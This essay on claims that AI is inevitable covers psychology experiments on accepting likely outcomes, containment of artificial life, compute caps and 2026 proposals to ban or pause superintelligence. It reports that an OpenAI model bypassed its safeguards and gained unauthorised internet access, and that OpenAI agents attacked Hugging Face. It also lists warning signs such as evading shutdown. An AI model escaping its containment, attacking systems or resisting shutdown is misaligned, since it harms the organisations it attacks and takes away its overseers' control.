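The AI Now Institute argues more bluntly that the promise of AGI is central to the companies' pitch to investors, gives each company the excuse that another would build AGI anyway, and lets governments do nothing about the harm that present systems cause. The institute campaigns on the subject and supports these claims mostly with examples. A company that raises money by promising AGI may also sincerely expect to build it.

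### The history behind the belief

Fisher and Severini ask what a person has to assume about history to believe that AI will transform society. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and each side into a strong and a weak camp. Strong transformationalists, such as Ray Kurzweil, treat the change as certain, while weak ones, such as Nick Bostrom, treat it as probable. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts and get different answers. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful forecasts so far ahead.

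Fisher and Severini think these camps disagree less about computers than about three broader questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology will keep accelerating, advance steadily or stagnate. Kurzweil, for instance, treats the history of technology as a series of S-shaped curves, each rising and levelling off, which together form an exponential curve. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks the overall curve will level off too. But skeptics can also trust such curves too much. Modis once used them to estimate that internet use would stabilise at around 72 per cent of the population, and in the United States it has passed 90.

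They also suspect that the evidence is partly circular. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. Yet about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had run, where people were more likely to take such predictions seriously. The respondents' existing beliefs may therefore have influenced the results that appeared to confirm them. Later surveys of thousands of researchers are less open to this objection, though people who expect little from AI may still be less inclined to answer.

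Fisher and Severini overstate what a believer has to prove when they say that to think AGI is on the horizon, one must argue that technology will continue to advance exponentially. Steady progress would also reach human level if AI were already close enough to it. Tests of what models can do, and measurements of how much they speed up research, provide direct evidence on this, so the dispute is easier to test than the two suggest. They do not claim to have discredited the forecast. Their case is strongest against people who are certain of the forecast, because such people must be sure of every assumption behind it.

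### Whether people accept what they think is certain

Talk of inevitability might persuade people by making an unwelcome outcome seem less unwelcome. Psychologists have tested this with elections, fees and laws. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans just before the 2000 US presidential election. They gave people different information about how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win, then asked how desirable each result would be. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if they opposed him.

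In another experiment, 203 students judged possible changes to their tuition fees. When a change was large enough to matter to them, they judged it more desirable if they had been told it was more likely, whether it was an increase or a cut. Earlier studies had found that people tend to rate likely events as desirable, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. But those correlations could have come from wishful thinking, in which people expect what they want. By varying the stated likelihood, Kay and colleagues could show that expectations also affect wants.

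A later pair of experiments found that certainty and high probability can have opposite effects. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would do so if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Among frequent drivers, those who read that the change was certain liked it better than the first group did (a standardised effect of 0.41), and those who read that it was probable liked it less (−0.40). Students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

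In the second experiment, 258 US residents read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. They said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when a US ban was certain, and more when there was even a small chance that officials would reject it. A ban in India had no such effect. This makes it unlikely that people simply took the government's decision as a sign that the ban was sensible, because they would then have responded the same way to the Indian ban.

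Laurin and colleagues call the hostile response "reactance", an urge to defend a threatened freedom. Their results suggest why a persuader might prefer "inevitable" to "very likely", but also that the word could backfire. The volunteers had no reason to doubt what they were told about a law taking effect, but someone who hears an executive call AI inevitable can easily doubt it, and would then be in the same position as the volunteers who saw a small chance of escape. The researchers point out that people's belief that a change is certain may matter more than whether it is, and that some changes may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to accept.

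These experiments are a limited guide to AI. The groups were small, about 25 students each in the first experiment and 32 people in the second, and one of the main results in the first narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The volunteers gave their opinions once, within minutes, about laws that would change their lives slightly, and none was deciding whether to build anything.

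Field studies have followed people for longer and through real changes. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared opinions in the days just before and after an expected change. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it took effect, and people in Ontario did the same with new restrictions on smoking. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin explains that we start "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better" as soon as the change happens, more than we did while waiting for it. The effect varies with the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade, but that attitudes moved less after the court legalised same-sex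 marriage.

If people react to AI as they did in the water bottle case, they will accept a product more readily once it is released than when they are only told that nobody can prevent it. A poll taken after the release would then overstate how willing they had been to have it built.

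## What societies can do

People who expect artificial life or strong AI (human-level AI) can prepare for it, shape what its builders make, slow the work down or prohibit it. These responses depend on different assumptions about how much people can change the future. A government that retrains workers or stockpiles vaccines needs to assume only that the technology may arrive. Setting standards makes sense only if builders could make the technology well or badly, and slowing the work makes sense only if its arrival can be delayed. Prohibition makes sense only if the authorities can stop nearly everyone, or if stopping most people is worth the effort.

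| Response | If it will certainly arrive someday | If it will probably arrive | If it may never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Essential | Sensible | Sensible where it is cheap or useful anyway |
| Shape | Sensible while the form is still open | Sensible | Sensible, though the work may help to bring the thing about |
| Slow down | Sensible if people use the time | Sensible if people use the time | Sensible, and the delay might become permanent |
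| Prohibit | Can only delay it | May prevent or delay it | May prevent it |

All four responses have some use even if artificial life or strong AI is certain to arrive, because a prohibition that eventually fails still gives societies more time. Slowing or prohibiting development would be pointless only if arrival by a fixed date were certain whatever anyone did, which is a much stronger claim.

The responses can also undermine each other. People who shape a technology usually have to learn how to build it, and what they learn spreads. A government that prepares very visibly for human-level machines also signals to investors that it doesn't intend to stop their development.

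### How much delay is worth having

The earlier example of a slower rival showed that delay can be worth having even when arrival is certain. How much delay is worth having depends on what people do with the time. Suppose that strong AI is certain to arrive, that its arrival today would carry a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and that safety research halves this risk every five years. Give a good outcome 100 points and a disaster 0, and subtract one point for each year that people go without the benefits. After a delay of T years, the expected value is

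100 × (1 − 0.2 × 2^(−T/5)) − T

The value is 80 with no delay and 85 with a delay of either five or ten years, and it peaks at a delay of about seven years. With a twenty-year delay it is about 79, slightly worse than not waiting.

If the risk stays at 20 per cent, every year of delay is a loss. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is therefore about whether safety research can advance without more capable systems to study. If it can't, stopping the development of those systems would also prevent the risk from being halved.

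### Shaping and containing artificial life

In 1990 Farmer and Belin recommended shaping artificial life. They expected people to determine the "form and innate drives" of artificial organisms, at least at the outset, and thought that organisms built for productive work would turn out better than those built for war. They also thought it natural for humanity to have successors, and wrote that shunning artificial life without deeper consideration showed "a shallow anthropocentrism". Someone could accept everything they say about the dangers but prefer a ban because they don't want humanity to have a successor, however enlightened.

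Farmer and Belin's worst case was military, and they illustrated it with the plot of *Fiasco*, a novel by Stanisław Lem. Two hostile powers put weapons into orbit around their planet. As each side learns to jam the other's signals, both give their weapons more autonomy. They also make them self-reproducing, because lifting material into space is hard. The weapons evolve into an ecology that neither side controls. A general could defend every step in this story, which is why Farmer and Belin wanted treaties before such weapons existed.

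Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before it was widely used. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. They have found it much harder to agree on autonomous weapons. Talks at the United Nations began in 2014 and had not produced a treaty by 2025.

Farmer and Belin also described containment. One of their examples was VENUS, a version of Core War by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues. Its programs mutate and need "resources", supplied at a steady rate like sunshine, to run. They can run only inside a specialised environment, so they cannot escape into the computer's operating system. According to Farmer and Belin, all responsible researchers in the field took this precaution. They knew the risk of uncontained programs because in 1988 a self-copying program had brought computers at many American universities and national laboratories to a standstill.

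This kind of containment is reliable because no other machine can run the creatures' instructions, but that also keeps them from doing much useful work. An AI agent is valuable because it can operate ordinary computers. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. If Farmer and Belin were right that economic pressure would drive artificial life towards greater sophistication, the same pressure would push its makers to loosen the containment.

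### What people might owe to artificial creatures

The last of the fourteen open problems that Bedau and colleagues listed in 2000 was to establish ethical principles for artificial life. They named four concerns:

- Engineered organisms that spread and evolve could change the biosphere quickly and irreversibly, and similar creatures in software could damage systems that people depend on, such as the internet.
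- Much of ethics rests on the sanctity of human life, and new kinds of life may change how people think about death, mind and religion.
- Rules protect human and animal research subjects, but no comparable rules protected artificial creatures.
- Military and commercial uses could give researchers conflicts of interest, and so could obligations to whoever funds them.

Concern for the biosphere can conflict with concern for artificial creatures. The obvious way to deal with a program that threatens to spread is to erase it, but this is much harder to justify if the program can suffer.

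Thiel and colleagues argued for studying the ethics of how we treat artificial creatures before anyone makes one whose welfare matters. They wrote that genetic engineering had already moved faster than the ethics needed to judge it, but that artificial life might leave time to think. They also pointed out that a programmer chooses the world a digital creature lives in. If the creature can suffer, its maker is responsible for that world as well as for how people treat the creature afterwards.

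They proposed that university ethics committees should review some artificial-life projects, as they review animal experiments, if there turned out to be good reasons to take the creatures' interests seriously. Otherwise, philosophers could keep a "watching brief" and check from time to time whether anything had changed. Their best example is the rule that scientists should use models instead of animals where possible, because a sufficiently complex model of an animal might itself become something that scientists ought not to harm.

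Philosophers disagree about which property would give a creature moral status. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, review the main candidates, including consciousness, the capacity for pleasure and pain, cognitive ability and membership of a social group. A being could have some of these and lack others. David Chalmers imagines one like Spock in *Star Trek*, with rich conscious experience and excellent judgement but no pleasure or pain. It seems wrong to treat such a being as a mere tool, even though it cannot suffer. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel add that makers may have special duties to their creations, like those of a parent to a child, because the creations depend on them and never agreed to be vulnerable.

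They recommend considering a rule, which Schwitzgebel proposed earlier with Mara Garza, against making AI systems when it is unclear whether they would deserve moral consideration similar to a human's. The rule would guard against abusing something that matters as much as a person, and against sacrificing people's interests for something that doesn't matter at all. But it might prohibit a great deal, because theories of consciousness range from those on which it is almost everywhere to those on which only the most sophisticated organisms have it. For anyone who takes that whole range seriously, the status of many systems will be unclear.

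Lawmakers can act before philosophers agree on a theory of consciousness. Britain extended its animal welfare law to octopuses, crabs and their relatives after a 2021 review of the evidence that they feel pain. A legislature could similarly decide now what evidence would bring a digital creature under protection and who would assess it, though it could settle little else in advance.

### Who oversees synthetic cells

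No single authority is responsible for synthetic cells. In the United States, institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for such research must follow the agency's guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA, which require a local biosafety committee to review many experiments. Privately funded laboratories may not have to follow them. The 2024 guidelines exempt most work on DNA that is not inside a cell, organism or virus, so whether they cover something like SpudCell depends partly on whether a membrane full of purified parts counts as a cell. European Union rules are similarly unclear because they apply to micro-organisms whose genetic material someone has altered, and a cell assembled from parts never had an original genome to alter.

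President Obama's bioethics commission reviewed the field in 2010, after the Venter team announced its bacterium with a synthetic genome. The commission recommended "prudent vigilance" and saw no need for a moratorium or a new agency. That approach is still reasonable for SpudCell, which cannot live without the supplies its makers give it. It would be a poor approach to a synthetic cell that could feed itself outdoors. Regulators could decide which rules apply to such a cell before anyone makes one.

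### Aguirre's plan to close the gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives a detailed plan for strong AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He wants governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. By AGI he means a system that matches or exceeds the best people in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. His plan would still allow systems with only one or two of these properties, such as the Go program AlphaGo, which was superhuman but narrow.

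The plan begins with computing power because chips, unlike software, are scarce and can be counted. Developers would have to report any model that uses more than 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ a second. Governments would then impose hard caps, initially 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ a second. The speed cap is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, a developer would reach the total cap in 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months.

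The chips would help enforce the caps. Many phones already contain hardware that lets them run only approved software, and Aguirre proposes similar features for AI chips. A chip could connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a fresh licence. An inspector could check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

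Aguirre admits that caps this high would not stop every dangerous system, so he also proposes liability. Anyone who built a system combining all three properties would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they were not at fault, and every company involved would share that liability. In some cases executives would face criminal charges. Developers could escape this strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable. Courts could order dangerous work to stop, and a licensing system would follow.

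The international agreement Aguirre proposes would first require the United States and China each to be persuaded that superintelligence is not worth building, because neither could control it. A treaty would then assure each country that the other was not cheating. Aguirre concedes that efforts to stop great powers from developing something they badly want don't have a good record.

The caps would also become less effective as training requires less computing. In a study of image recognition that Aguirre cites, the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, or about 98-fold in five years. At that rate, keeping the same abilities out of reach for five years would mean lowering the cap from 10²⁷ operations to about 10²⁵, the level at which only reporting was originally required. Aguirre accepts that the caps would become harder to maintain, and presents them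 as a way to gain time and control.

Another difficulty is that buyers have a reason to seek alternatives to a chip that someone else can switch off. China is the most likely to seek one, and the plan needs its cooperation more than any other country's. Whoever issued the licences would also have enormous power over the economy. Aguirre acknowledges that, within a country, the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computing, and suggests that several parties might have to approve each licence. This would make abuse less likely, but it would also create more opportunities to block a decision.

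A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so liability alone is not enough. Aguirre acknowledges that regulation would eventually have to take over for the largest risks, but he argues that courts and legislatures could clarify liability much sooner than they could write detailed technical standards.

The other main objection is that the plan would give up too much. Aguirre replies that people can get almost everything they want from "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that stay under human control. But he also says that people are so effective because they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and this combination would presumably make a machine researcher effective too. Tools that wait for human direction would be slower in some fields. He also admits that improving a system in one of the three respects tends to improve it in the others, so a system built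 as a tool might not remain one.

By a rough calculation, this objection succeeds only if a year's delay would lower the chance of human extinction by less than 0.0075 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year. If unrestricted AI would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths and Tool AI would prevent none, the delay would result in 600,000 preventable deaths, or 0.0075 per cent of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Anyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility, and that a year's work could make it even slightly less likely, should accept the delay, while someone who thinks the year would change nothing should reject it.

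### Calls for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural networks, along with Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Because the prohibition would be conditional, people who expect superintelligence to be developed eventually could sign the statement without contradiction.

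A year later, legislators in the United States and Britain were proposing bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same day, Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

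HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* gives the most detailed account of the bill's terms. The bill would ban developing, deploying, possessing or funding a system that surpasses people in most cognitive fields or could plan to undermine human control. The ban would also cover systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or recursively improving themselves. A company that broke the law could lose its assets and have to dissolve, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also require the government to seek agreements with other countries.

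The bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the new department had a review process. That threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap and, by common estimates, about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The warning signs might also apply to existing systems, given what OpenAI's model did in September. The bill is therefore much broader than a ban on systems that are still far off, which would make it more effective if it passed but also makes it harder to pass.

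Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. If it passed, President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

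Some voters are slowing AI down without any view on superintelligence. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres that November, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. Voters worried mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. These votes cannot stop a company from building elsewhere, but they show that people can restrain a technology without agreeing on whether it is inevitable.

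### What the promises of 2026 commit anyone to

President Trump has refused to slow AI development, and the Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" it. His administration has preferred voluntary agreements. Most of the statements and agreements made since October 2025 are not legally binding, and most of the binding ones do not limit the pace of development.

| Statement or agreement | What it commits anyone to |
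|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Nothing; the signatories ask governments to act |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing in law |
| Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Anthropic promises to take in outside evaluators; OpenAI has pledged to match it |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The governments agree to further talks and a channel for AI incidents |
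| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Anthropic's measures, November 2026 | Anthropic delays one training run and waits before using new models to improve their successors |
| OpenAI's essay, November 2026 | Nothing yet; it proposes limits and common standards |

Amodei's September essay also asked for coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, but Anthropic could commit only itself. The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called it morally binding, but no court could enforce it. An auditor can usefully check whether a company follows its own rules, but that does not give the auditor the power to stop a training run.

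The channel between Washington and Beijing might keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it does not limit what either country may build. The treaty Aguirre wants would still have to begin with talks of some kind, and the two governments had planned another exchange by November. When leaders at the United Nations called for restraint that September, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement* and asked for practical solutions.

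On 30 November both companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of its builders and the societies that govern it. His position resembles Farmer and Belin's view that people can shape the technology but shouldn't try to stop it. He now wants Congress to require some of this shaping. His proposals, as set out in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), include risk assessments before each new training run, mandatory outside testing and a regulator able to ban the release of a dangerous model.

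Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and requiring new safeguards before systems pass each threshold. They also asked for common standards, so that a careful company would not lose out to a hasty one. This fits the stag hunt described earlier, in which each side is willing to hold back if it can rely on the others to do the same.

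Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts think the law Amodei proposes would still allow dangerous progress. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small.

### What the pauses show

Developers had paused some of their work by then. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models because of the unauthorised internet access, and said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

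*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to gain time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. The delay, which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, did not follow an incident. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said that he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

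Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, since it delays the use of one generation of models to develop the next.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when to resume. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. However, it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something.

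The pauses show that a leading developer can stop despite competition, but they are much weaker evidence that it could stop for long. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead, so Anthropic could delay for that long without falling behind China. Three years is three to six times the lead, so a company that stopped for that long would fall behind unless its rivals stopped too.

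People also disagree about how long a stop needs to be. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first and that people can build it safely.

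Amodei's claim that a general pause is infeasible is an untested prediction, because governments have not yet seriously tried to agree on one. Lifland's plan would test it, but the United States would lose part of its lead if China ignored the pause. The pauses of 2026 did not test it, because each company acted alone and stopped only for weeks. A test would require rivals to stop together, let outsiders inspect their data centres, and stay stopped even when one of them could pull ahead.
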